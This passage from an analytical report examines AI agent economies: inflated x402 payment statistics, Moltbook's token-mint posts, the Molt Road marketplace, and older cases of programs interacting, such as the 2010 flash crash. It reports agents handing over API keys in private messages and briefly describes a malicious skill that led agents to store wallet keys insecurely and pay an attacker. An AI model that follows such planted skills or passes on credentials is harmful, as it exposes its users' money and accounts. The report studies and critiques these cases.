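The growth came from more payments per wallet, not from new customers. The number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. The October surge followed the launch of PING, a token that people could create by paying over x402. The November surge consisted of three wallets paying themselves. The largest lasting fall began on 1 January, the day Coinbase, the biggest facilitator, started charging for each payment. Some large clusters were closing down at about the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole fall. A new version of x402, announced in December, had no visible effect on the count.

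### How the headline figures were counted

The most widely quoted dollar figure comes from x402.org, the protocol's own website. Bloomberg used it to report that agents had spent 24 million dollars in 30 days. ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives the period as 5 February to 7 March 2026. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares this figure with two other counts for the same period. Allium's blockchain data gave about 3 million dollars. A filter from the analytics firm Artemis, which flags wallets that pay themselves or pass money in circles, reduced the total to 1.6 million.

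Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, a venture firm that invests in this industry, so he had little reason to understate the number. He defends x402 by arguing that companies such as Stripe and Google are building for a future in which agents do most of the buying, and are not counting on 1.6 million dollars a month.

Splunk's *The Agent Economy* gives the 24 million dollar figure alongside about 75 million payments for "the last thirty days", and Solana Compass' *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions for the first time* (2026) still gave 75.41 million payments a month in late August. These monthly counts look odd beside those of Ling and colleagues, who found only 25.3 million payments on Base from January to 23 June. Adding all 49.5 million payments they counted over the full 280 days on Solana, the other main blockchain for x402, brings the total to slightly below 75 million.

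The number would fit the end of 2025 much better, since Base alone had 64.3 million payments in November. The website's counter may have stopped updating around then. If so, most of the 24 million dollars that Bloomberg reported probably came from three wallets paying themselves.

| Source | Figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402.org, quoted by Bloomberg | $24 million | 30 days to 7 March 2026 | The website's own counter |
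| Allium, quoted by Levine | About $3 million | Same 30 days | x402 payments on blockchains |
| Artemis, quoted by Levine | $1.6 million | Same 30 days | The same, without suspected wash trades |
| Coinbase, quoted by Splunk | Over 169 million payments | First year | Payments, from 590,000 "buyers" |
| Chainalysis, quoted by Ishtiaque | 138.5 million payments | To end of September 2026 | Payments on Base |
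| Ling and colleagues | 136.7 million payments, $44.1 million | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Payments on Base through known facilitators |

The buyers in Coinbase's figure are probably wallets, and one operator can have hundreds. Chainalysis must have counted payments differently from Ling and colleagues, because its total is only 1.8 million higher even though it covers another 14 weeks. At the average daily rate that Ling and colleagues found for 2026, those weeks would have added about 14 million payments.

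Some data providers count every such payment as trade. Dune's documentation, for example, describes a dataset that identifies x402 payments by the facilitator's address and labels them as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. The dataset would seem to give the same label to the three wallets' payments to themselves.

Payment companies have also published filtered totals. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on research with Artemis that Visa paid for, reports that x402 handled 15.0 million dollars in 109.6 million payments from May 2025 to 21 April 2026. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to about 14 cents. For the rival Machine Payments Protocol, Visa reports 25,000 dollars in the protocol's first few weeks.

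Outsiders cannot check the Artemis filter because the firm keeps its rules private to stop operators from designing around them. According to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*, the filter classed an average of 63.94 percent of payments as "gamed" between November 2025 and early February 2026, and 90.21 percent on the worst day. Forkast gives the firm's estimate as about half and puts real trade at 28,000 to 40,000 dollars a day. That is towards the middle of the range that Ling and colleagues found.

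CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that filtered volume fell 77 percent from its November peak of $5.15 million, while the number of payments recovered to 2.89 million by May 2026.

Estimates of the wider agent economy vary even more. *OKX Ventures Maps AI Agent Economy as x402 Transactions Crater 92%* (Kim, 2026) reports that Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents, had reached $479 million of "agentic gross domestic product" (aGDP). Real x402 trade was about $14,000 a day at the time, and at that rate would take 94 years to reach the same total. The two figures measure different things, but readers could easily mistake either for the size of the market.

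Counting the jobs that agents do for each other gives a much smaller number. *Counterparty check*, a live display from the start-up ASPERN, lists 411,801 such jobs on Base and $1.0 million settled between agents in total. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average job paid about $2.43. ASPERN also attributes 78 percent of the agent payments it tracks to 2,748 addresses that pay continuously, which could be either busy agents or scripts.

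### How many payers are agents

Even real customers on x402 are not necessarily agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate how many are. By September 2026, known facilitators had handled 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two wallets, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million.

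Hodge then applied a loose test and a strict one. Under the loose test, a payer might be an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. Under the strict test, it also had to continue this pattern for months, and either appear in an ERC-8004 registry, the public directory of agents, or have paid more than one seller. Agents' spending made up 7.5 percent of the remaining money (about $1.9 million) under the loose test and 0.6 percent (about $154,000) under the strict test. Hodge estimates agents' spending in 2026 at $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

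Hodge's strict figure is close to the $187,861 that Ling and colleagues could trace to a named service, but this is probably a coincidence, because Hodge looked for payers that behave like agents and Ling and colleagues looked for payments between parties with no known link. The two methods also miss different things. Hodge's minimum of ten buyers would let in a group like lnpay's 337 wallets but exclude a new business with nine honest customers.

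The test for varying amounts excludes some obvious agents. For example, a research agent that pays a fixed tenth of a cent for each freight price would count as a script. The method could also count a script that buys from several services as an agent. Hodge acknowledges that the method may understate agents' spending, because many of today's agents may use only one service.

Chainalysis takes a more optimistic view of similar data. According to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, the median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. This suggests that people now create wallets to make such payments. A Turkish news article, *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, reports that the share of wallets refilled within 30 days rose from 70.6 to 89.3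 percent, which Chainalysis sees as a sign that use has gone beyond one-off trials.

Both changes would also occur if more of the wallets belonged to scripted groups. An operator who creates 300 wallets to raise a payment count will use them at once and refill them when they run out. The refill rate also gives these groups more weight because it covers only wallets that paid on at least two days. In the study by Ling and colleagues, 73 percent of all payers were active on a single day, compared with about 2 percent of those in the fictitious and internal groups.

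Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that Chainalysis counted over 100 million "agentic transactions" on Base within about three quarters and treated this as a significant threshold. Ling and colleagues, by contrast, argue that such a count mainly reflects how cheaply operators can produce payments.

### What the blockchain leaves out

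Levine paid Allium 47 cents over x402 for the data in his article. He may have typed the requests himself, run a short script or used an agent. The payments would look the same in each case, so they can't show whether an agent made the purchase, even though Levine is named and has described it in public. Only his own logs or the seller's could help to distinguish the three possibilities.

The blockchain does not show whether the seller delivered anything, and researchers can only guess what the money bought, sometimes by looking up the recipient in the catalogue. Levine lists offerings including web scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages) at a cent per query, browser sessions, generated images and sales contacts. But Hodge found that a single payment contract accounted for most of the identifiable trade in the first half of 2026, and that by mid-year payments for AI services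 were passing through a shared router. An outsider who sees money reach the router may not be able to tell which business finally received it.

These counts leave out some payments, including those that sellers settle themselves, those that Circle combines in bulk, and those that agents make by card or from a cloud provider account. The upper figure of 20.26 million dollars is therefore a limit on one kind of payment on one blockchain, and agents' total spending could be higher.

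These gaps matter for the record test, which depends on whether an overseer has a usable record. Anyone can find an x402 payment, but Ling and colleagues had to map half a million wallets to show that most payments were not evidence of independent trade, and they still could not estimate the amount of independent trade to within a factor of 100. Hodge adds that each agent payment is too small to trigger most financial controls, and that the payments are too numerous for controls designed for human customers.

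Payment records do not capture exchange without money, such as the votes and queue places that agents traded in the experiments. The theory predicts that unrecorded exchange will mainly involve things like these, which agents cannot buy, so a small x402 market is not evidence that such exchange is rare.

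## What agents did on Moltbook and Molt Road

Moltbook is an online forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with communities, posts, comments and votes, and it soon held millions of public messages from agents. Agents there claimed tokens, advertised services and wrote about earning their own money, and some researchers saw an economy forming that no one had planned. It is much harder to tell what agents chose to do on Moltbook than in the trading experiments, because only the operators, not the researchers, knew what instructions each agent had.

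### How an agent comes to post

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook because he wanted his own agent to do more than answer emails, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into an assistant on the user's own computer, where it can manage files and use messaging apps. Users told their agents to join. Meta bought the site in March (*Governance by Design*, 2026).

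*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how Moltbook got agents to return to the forum regularly. An OpenClaw agent learns a new job from a "skill", a text file of instructions. Moltbook's skill instructs the agent to add the forum to its heartbeat, a timer that activates it at fixed intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The interval was about four hours until 5 February and 30 minutes after that.

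An agent that posts without a person prompting it still follows a schedule and a checklist that it didn't write. The checklist seems to have strongly influenced what agents did. Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but voting was not a step on the checklist, and 97.3 percent of the 6.7 million comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had no upvotes.

### Most posts were token commands

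Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the forum's first 61 days and found that 62.8 percent of them were not conversation at all. Nearly all of these were commands to mint a token, which means to claim newly created units of it. The rest launched new tokens or registered wallets. A typical post consisted of this line and nothing else:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

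The four parts name the protocol, the operation, the token and the amount, so the post is a claim to 100 units of a token called CLAW. MBC-20 is a set of rules adapted from an earlier scheme for issuing tokens on Bitcoin. In *MBC-20*, Ayan and the protocol's developer, floflo777, describe what happens to the post.

1. Moltbook publishes the line like any other text.
2. An indexer, a program that the protocol's developers run outside Moltbook, reads the post and adds 100 CLAW to the balance it keeps for that agent.
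3. A further post links the agent's name to a wallet on the Base blockchain.
4. Whoever controls the wallet can claim the balance as tokens on Base and offer them for sale on the developers' marketplace, for USDC or the cryptocurrency ether.

Until the last step, the CLAW exists only in the indexer's database. The developers could profit from later trading because they received a quarter of the 2 percent fee on trades in the token's pool, but the tokens were worth little. Zerion's *mbc-20*, an undated price listing, values the entire supply of 20.96 million CLAW at about 4,380 dollars. At that price, the CLAW from the post above was worth two cents.

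Minting is closer to collecting a coupon than to selling, because the agent that mints gains something and no other agent gives anything up. MBC-20 also has a command for transferring tokens, which one agent could use to pay another, but Ayan found that minting made up the vast majority of the activity. CLAW would have been a medium of exchange only if agents had accepted it for things they would otherwise have kept or sold for dollars, and even a large number of mint posts is not evidence that they did. Every command was a public post, so an overseer had a better record of the commands than of most x402 purchases.

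Of the 172,738 agents that posted, 63.7 percent posted only token commands, 32.7 percent posted only ordinary text, and 3.7 percent posted both. The overlap would probably be larger if agents had heard about the tokens in conversation and decided to take part.

According to Ayan, outside developers introduced the protocol and operators set up their agents to use it. Other evidence is consistent with this. ClawKit, a directory of OpenClaw skills, gives readers a command to type into their computer's terminal to install the minting skill. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found the same CLAW command 2,411 times under 136 names. About 14 percent of the agents in their data showed some sign of shared control, such as duplicate posts or numbered names, and one series of numbered names had 141 members.

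Some agents may still have installed the skill themselves, perhaps after an operator told them to make money. Ayan acknowledges that one cannot tell from the posts whether an agent, a script or a person sent them. A short script could produce the line above without a language model.

On 14 February, Moltbook added an instruction not to post cryptocurrency promotion in its main community. This was a rough test of whether agents or scripts were posting, since an agent that reads the instructions might comply but a script would continue. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that crypto posts there fell by 83 percent, from 24,055 a day to 4,167, and attribute the fall to the rule. But the crypto share of all posts in that community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. Total posts there must have fallen by about 80 percent, so the rule can explain only a small part of the drop in crypto posts. After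 another change to the instructions on 25 February, the crypto share rose to 53.1 percent.

### Telling agents from people by the clock

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used posting times to try to identify which agents were running on their own. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while people prompt agents whenever it suits them. Li measured how even the intervals were with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap.

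Suppose one agent makes five posts, with gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours between them. The gaps average 4 hours with a standard deviation of 0.7 hours, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.18. A second agent's gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. They also average 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.8 hours and the coefficient is 1.44. Li would class the first agent as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

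| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These shares cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. The other 82 percent of agents in Li's data posted too rarely to classify. Li's sample must also have missed most of the minting wave. Li describes its 226,938 posts, which run to 10 February, as the complete public record, but Ayan counted 371,221 posts on 9 February alone, 96 percent of them token commands. The shares are therefore weak evidence about the agents that minted.

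Li checked the method using an outage at the start of February, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours because of a security hole. (Li's start and end times are 68 hours apart, but the start date is probably a day too early.) Moltbook reset every agent's login details before it reopened. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that the agents with people behind them came back first, as one would expect if the method works.

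However, the reset affected every agent, and each needed its owner to reconnect it. The agents that returned early were those with attentive owners, who did not necessarily write their agents' posts. Li is also inconsistent, writing elsewhere that the regular agents resumed posting first and did not need to be reconnected.

### Why a machine can look like a person

Irregular timing is weak evidence of human involvement. *Autoreflection* (2026) briefly discusses Li's method and partly agrees with it, but lists other causes of irregular timing: a mention by another agent triggers a reply, the forum's rate limit forces a retry, the laptop shuts down, or the user's paid allowance of model use runs out. An agent may also check the forum and decide not to post. Applying Li's formula to a few invented, fully automatic agents shows how much these causes affect the result.

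| What the automatic agent does | Coefficient | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every 4 hours, but once finds nothing to post at eight checks in a row (gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 36 hours) | 1.15 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every 4 hours for 14 days, apart from the 44-hour outage | 1.02 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every 4 hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |

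The second row applies if the outage counts as an ordinary gap. The third simulates Moltbook's change of schedule on 5 February, in the middle of Li's observation period. An agent that followed the forum's schedule perfectly could have ended up in the wrong class because the schedule changed.

Real agents can also post at irregular intervals without a person's involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running in early March and found that 99 had irregular timing. The busiest had produced 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for a person to type them. The scores are not directly comparable with Li's because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted both posts and comments, while Li used only posts.

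Regular timing is better evidence of automation, as *Autoreflection* accepts, but it shows only that a schedule was running. An operator who sets a script to post the same mint command every half hour will get a very low coefficient, even though the "autonomous" agent has decided nothing. This may have happened in Li's data, where one cluster of 156 posts about "CLAW Mint" was classified as 64 percent autonomous.

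Li checked the timing classes against two other signals, the wording of the posts and the owners' social-media accounts, and found no significant association with either. Li argues that the signals capture separate aspects of human influence, since an operator can promote a product on a regular schedule. That may be right, but the labels then rest mainly on evidence from the outage, which is open to the objections above.

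Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and infer that people were using most agents interactively. But OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, so an agent on a laptop may stop when its owner closes the lid. The payers of x402 catalogue services were active at similar hours, and either explanation could account for their pattern too.

### Who stood behind the accounts

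Better evidence of human involvement came from the security hole. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that anyone could read and change the site's whole database because of a faulty setting in code that Schlicht said AI had written for him. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents at the time, but *Hacking Moltbook* lists only about 17,000 owners in the database, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with a simple web request.

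The average of 88 probably reflects how accounts were registered more than how agents behaved. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that a researcher showed one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts because registration had no rate limit. Ayan's data contain only 175,036 agents over two months, so most of the 1.5 million seem never to have written anything.

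Zerhoudi and colleagues reach a very different result for later agent profiles. They found 106,916 linked accounts on X, and all but eight had exactly one agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms and that each agent had its own human. This doesn't follow, because a person can open many accounts on X. Of the linked accounts, 98.8 percent still had the default picture, and the median number of followers was zero. Throwaway accounts would look like this, and they would also explain why 136 agents posted the same line.

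Agents on Moltbook could send private messages, and Wiz found 4,060 private conversations in the database. Some contained working credentials, such as keys to OpenAI accounts. Such a key lets the recipient run a language model at somebody else's expense, so handing it over easily meets the consequence test. OpenAI would not have seen the handover, and the key's owner might not have either. Wiz doesn't report that anyone gave something in return, and it describes the senders as agents in one place and users in another. Still, these messages are the closest thing on Moltbook to an unrecorded transfer of something valuable, and researchers who collected only public posts could not have seen them.

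### What posts about financial independence are evidence of

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different team from the timing study, took the posts more at face value in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. They used software to sort the titles of 106,136 English posts into 150 clusters, then named the clusters and grouped them into themes by hand. About 18 percent of the posts fell under economic activity. In their interpretation, agents were driving an autonomous economy, hiring one another, and pursuing "financial sovereignty" by building up money that humans did not control. One agent wrote that it wanted to "be the first agent to pay my own server bills".

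Li and colleagues' method assumes part of this conclusion. They adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. This is often useful, as with chess programs. But a study that interprets posts by assuming that the writers have desires can't then cite the posts as evidence of those desires.

A sentence about server bills may have a more ordinary source. The operator may have asked for it or written it into the file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. The model may be repeating a familiar theme from its training data or from a post it has just read. The forum may also have suggested it. In a timing study, Li found the phrase "my human" in 17.2 percent of posts before the outage and traced it to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested sharing something "you helped your human with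 today".

Some of the posts also look like advertising. Li and colleagues quote one in which an agent asks for upvotes so that the fees from a token can buy its owner a girlfriend. Whoever held the token stood to benefit from the attention, whatever the agent was trying to do.

Counting economic words has similar problems. Zhang and colleagues found 99,379 mentions of economic themes and list an economy among the institutions that agents developed spontaneously. They also found a crypto-related keyword in 55.5 percent of posts, but warn that this figure is inflated because "MOLT", which is part of the forum's name, was one of the keywords and alone matched 44,094 posts.

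An agent's claim to be earning a living is easier to check than a claim to be conscious. Evidence would include a wallet whose key the operator doesn't hold, income in it from someone other than the operator, and a hosting bill paid from it. The studies of Moltbook's posts report none of these, and the census of x402 payments found little independent trade that could have supplied the income. The posts are good evidence of what language models write when someone sends them to a forum full of other agents, but weak evidence of a lasting goal. They may still be harmful, since an agent with a wallet might read such a post and act on it.

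Agents on Moltbook also lacked the repeated dealings that informal trade depends on. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that when one agent interacted with another, the second responded in kind in 3.3 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7 percent had stopped posting and commenting before the last two days of the 40-day study. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Cha and Kim as finding that agents on the forum formed relationships based on attention but not on exchange.

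### Molt Road

Molt Road, a marketplace that appeared at the end of January 2026, offered agents a reason to trust each other even if they rarely met twice. The fullest account is *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (Cardiet, 2026), from the security company Vectra AI. The site was first called Open Road, and its creator described it as "Silk Road but for agents", after the illegal drug market that the FBI closed in 2013. Its early categories and listings imitated those of criminal markets, with contraband and stolen or forged digital goods.

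Agents registered through a software interface, posted listings and requests, and built reputations, while humans were only supposed to watch. Payment went through escrow, so neither side had to trust the other to deliver. But escrow left open the question of who judges the goods, and a commenter quoted by Cardiet asked who would decide when an agent delivered code that worked but was inefficient.

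By 4 February, neutral categories such as consulting and development had replaced Molt Road's illicit ones, and the listings had disappeared. The creator had begun to talk about replacing the site's fake credits with real payments. According to a Moltbook post on 8 February, tokens could leave Molt Road's treasury while its accounts recorded the withdrawal as failed. The site did not confirm this, but the claim suggests that some real tokens were in use by then. On 9 February the creator relaunched Molt Road as a game, with no tokens or wallets, in which agents collect items, trade them for credits and climb a ladder of criminal ranks.

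Cardiet's article recommends attack-detection software that Cardiet's company sells, so a second source would help. Hudson Rock's *The Autonomous Adversary* (1 February 2026) confirms that the site existed and had illicit listings. It goes much further than Cardiet and states that agents were trading stolen credentials and tools for breaking into computers. But Hudson Rock is also a security company, and its evidence is a screenshot of the listings, which doesn't show a completed sale. The company also accepts Moltbook's counter of 900,000 agents without question.

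The two accounts conflict on the most important point, and Cardiet's is more convincing because it rests on archived pages and follows the site for longer. It reports dozens of agents and some recorded trades, but the trades used credits that the site called fake, for goods that the site described as role-play. Daily quests encouraged agents to post listings and complete sales, so an agent could post a listing to finish a quest without having anything to sell. Like the invented sale of a kingdom between two chatbots, such trades fail the consequence test unless a buyer received something that worked, and neither company shows that one did.

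Molt Road is also poor evidence that agents build markets for themselves. A person chose the model, wrote the rules, supplied the escrow and shut the market down. Similarly, experimenters had to supply an exchange before their agents could trade reliably. Molt Road does show that one developer can put the infrastructure for an underground market online in under a week.

SC Media's *Novel AI agent-powered crypto scam uncovered* describes another "marketplace", in which real money was at stake. A user called BobVonNeumann published an OpenClaw skill that supposedly connected agents to a marketplace for software services, and the skill gained publicity on Moltbook. An agent that installed it stored its wallet key in plain text and bought worthless tokens, and the payment went to the attacker. On a blockchain, the payment would look like one agent paying another for a service.

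## What older automated markets show

Programs were trading with other programs in online retail, financial futures and cryptocurrency long before anyone gave a language model money to spend. The records of these markets cover many more transactions than the experiments do, and those transactions involved real money. Most of the programs followed fixed rules or learned one narrow task, so the records are poor evidence of how a language model would behave, but better evidence of what happens when programs respond to one another and nobody checks each response.

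### Two sellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, cost at least $1,730,045.91 on Amazon, while used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why by reloading the page for a week, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

Only two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 percent a round. Starting from the first price that Eisen saw, the factors produce this sequence:

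| Step | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | $1.730 million | $2.198 million |
| profnath reprices | $2.194 million | $2.198 million |
| bordeebook reprices | $2.194 million | $2.788 million |
| profnath reprices | $2.783 million | $2.788 million |
| bordeebook reprices | $2.783 million | $3.537 million |

The last figure is within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen recorded. Eight more rounds bring the price to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. A climb from about those prices to the peak would have taken 51 rounds, or roughly seven weeks.

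Each rule probably made sense to the seller who chose it. Eisen supposes that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. He guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better reviews to attract a buyer, so it had to charge enough to cover buying profnath's copy. Together, the two rules drove prices up because the product of their factors was above 1, which neither seller could calculate from its own settings. If both had used 0.9983, the price would have halved about every 200 rounds.

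Eisen does not report that anyone bought the book at these prices, so this was a pricing failure and not a trade between programs. A language-model agent might well recognise that no textbook is worth a million dollars, but its pricing would be harder to decode. Eisen worked out both rules from a few public prices, which would not work for an agent that reconsiders its instructions and past prices each time it sets a price.

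Experienced firms can get into similar loops. ForexLive (2019), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes one in Eurodollar futures, contracts whose value depends on dollar interest rates. Two firms' programs competed to be the market's biggest player, and the volume of market data rose tenfold over two months. Most of it was changes to quotes, not trades. The exchange, CME, responded with new penalties for firms that send too many messages.

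### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The spiral on Amazon probably earned the sellers nothing, but pricing software seems to have been profitable for German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the period around 2017, when software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to the stations. Their study tests in a real market what the experiments with language-model sellers could only simulate.

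Stations do not announce that they use such software. In a summary of the study, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain how their team inferred it. They looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in summer 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

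A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its margins were about to rise anyway. The team therefore estimated the effect of adoption using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, which it treated as a sign of head office support. The method works only if head office did not change something else that affected margins at the same time, such as its general pricing policy.

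| Stations | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters | Up about 15% |
| Stations with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopt | Up almost 40% |

The margin is the difference between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel. If a station made 10 cents a litre, a 15 percent rise would give it 11.5 cents, and a 40 percent rise would give it 14. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors put the average effect at 9 percent, and at 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

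The most informative result is that stations without competitors did not gain. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, they should have gained too. The team also found that once every station in a market had adopted the software, a station was more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, while its response to price increases did not change. This resembles the punishment that Tran and Yu look for as evidence of a cartel. Stations also match price cuts when they compete normally, but normal competition would not usually raise margins by 40 percent.

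Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software company. They also could not see which software each station used, so they could not tell whether two stations had learned separately to keep prices high or shared a supplier whose program used data from both.

Germany publishes petrol prices so that drivers can compare them. The same data let the researchers measure margins, and let each station's software track competitors' prices almost continuously. A complete public record can therefore help sellers coordinate as well as help an overseer catch them. A public log of agents' prices could do the same. The petrol stations' software had a much narrower task than a language-model agent, since it set a few prices and could not negotiate or offer a favour. If anything, that makes the result more worrying, because such simple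 programs apparently softened competition without communicating.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices fell by about 5 percent in a few minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its description at length. The fall started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about 50,000 dollars.

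| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them as the price falls |
| 2:45:28 | Open offers to buy cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
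| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

According to slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented later that month, the E-mini was 4.43 percent below the previous day's close at 2:40, 9.18 percent below at its lowest point and 3.48 percent below at 4:00.

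The fund's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule could increase sales even when no new long-term buyers had arrived, because volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program's target for the next minute is 9,000. If fast traders resell those contracts to one another and volume doubles, the target rises to 18,000. The official report's lessons, reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), warn that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb large orders.

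Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. They used the first three days to identify 16 high-frequency traders, accounts that bought and sold constantly but held little at any time. These accounts made up about a third of the volume. The relationship between their trading and price changes stayed the same during the crash. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further.

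The slower intermediaries, which the study calls market makers, did change their behaviour, but they never held more than 1,500 contracts. The two groups together could take on less than a tenth of what the fund had for sale. On this evidence, every program ran as designed, but nobody had checked whether the programs' rules would work together when one seller was so large.

### The dispute over the cause

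CME, which runs the E-mini market, rejected the emphasis on the fund. In its response, also on Misunderstood Finance, CME pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program ran. It argued that the orders were a legitimate hedge and that the market had turned pessimistic before they arrived. Within days of the crash, CME Group (2010) had said that it found no trading in its markets that seemed erroneous or had contributed to the fall in shares.

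CME had an interest in defending its market, and trading volume is the wrong comparison if many of the trades were the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. It is better to compare the fund's order with what other traders were willing to hold, and by that measure it was huge. But the regulators' account is not fully independent of the academic one, because its description of the E-mini market drew on an early version of the Kirilenko study. Other researchers found signs of abnormal order flow hours before the crash. The data company Nanex argued that the fund always waited for buyers to come to it, but Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

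In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which they said had also contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. But he had used the same tactics on many other days, so they cannot by themselves explain why the market crashed when it did.

The evidence suggests that people at a fund set off the 2010 flash crash by giving a program an order with no price limit, and that other trading programs then made it worse. A 2014 version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues similarly concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Tomašev and colleagues, who use the crash as a warning, instead blame trading algorithms for setting it off. The closest equivalent with language-model agents would be a badly specified instruction from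 one large principal, which many other agents then react to.

Investigators of such a case would probably have less data. The E-mini traded on a single exchange, whose records identified the account behind each trade. Even so, the official report took almost five months, and researchers still disagreed years later. Nobody would hold a comparable record of a sequence of purchases across several agent platforms, blockchains and card networks.

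### What trading halts did

Trading in the E-mini stopped for only five seconds, and its price stabilised when trading resumed. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, and the exchange then reopened with an auction. The official report concludes that pauses give people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. But one recovery is weak evidence for this, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. The older circuit breakers, meant to stop the whole stock market after a large fall, were not triggered.

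Many firms had also paused their own trading programs. This protected each firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else, and the regulators thought simultaneous withdrawals could turn a shortage of buyers into a crisis. A market-wide pause avoids this problem because no one has to trade while buyers are leaving.

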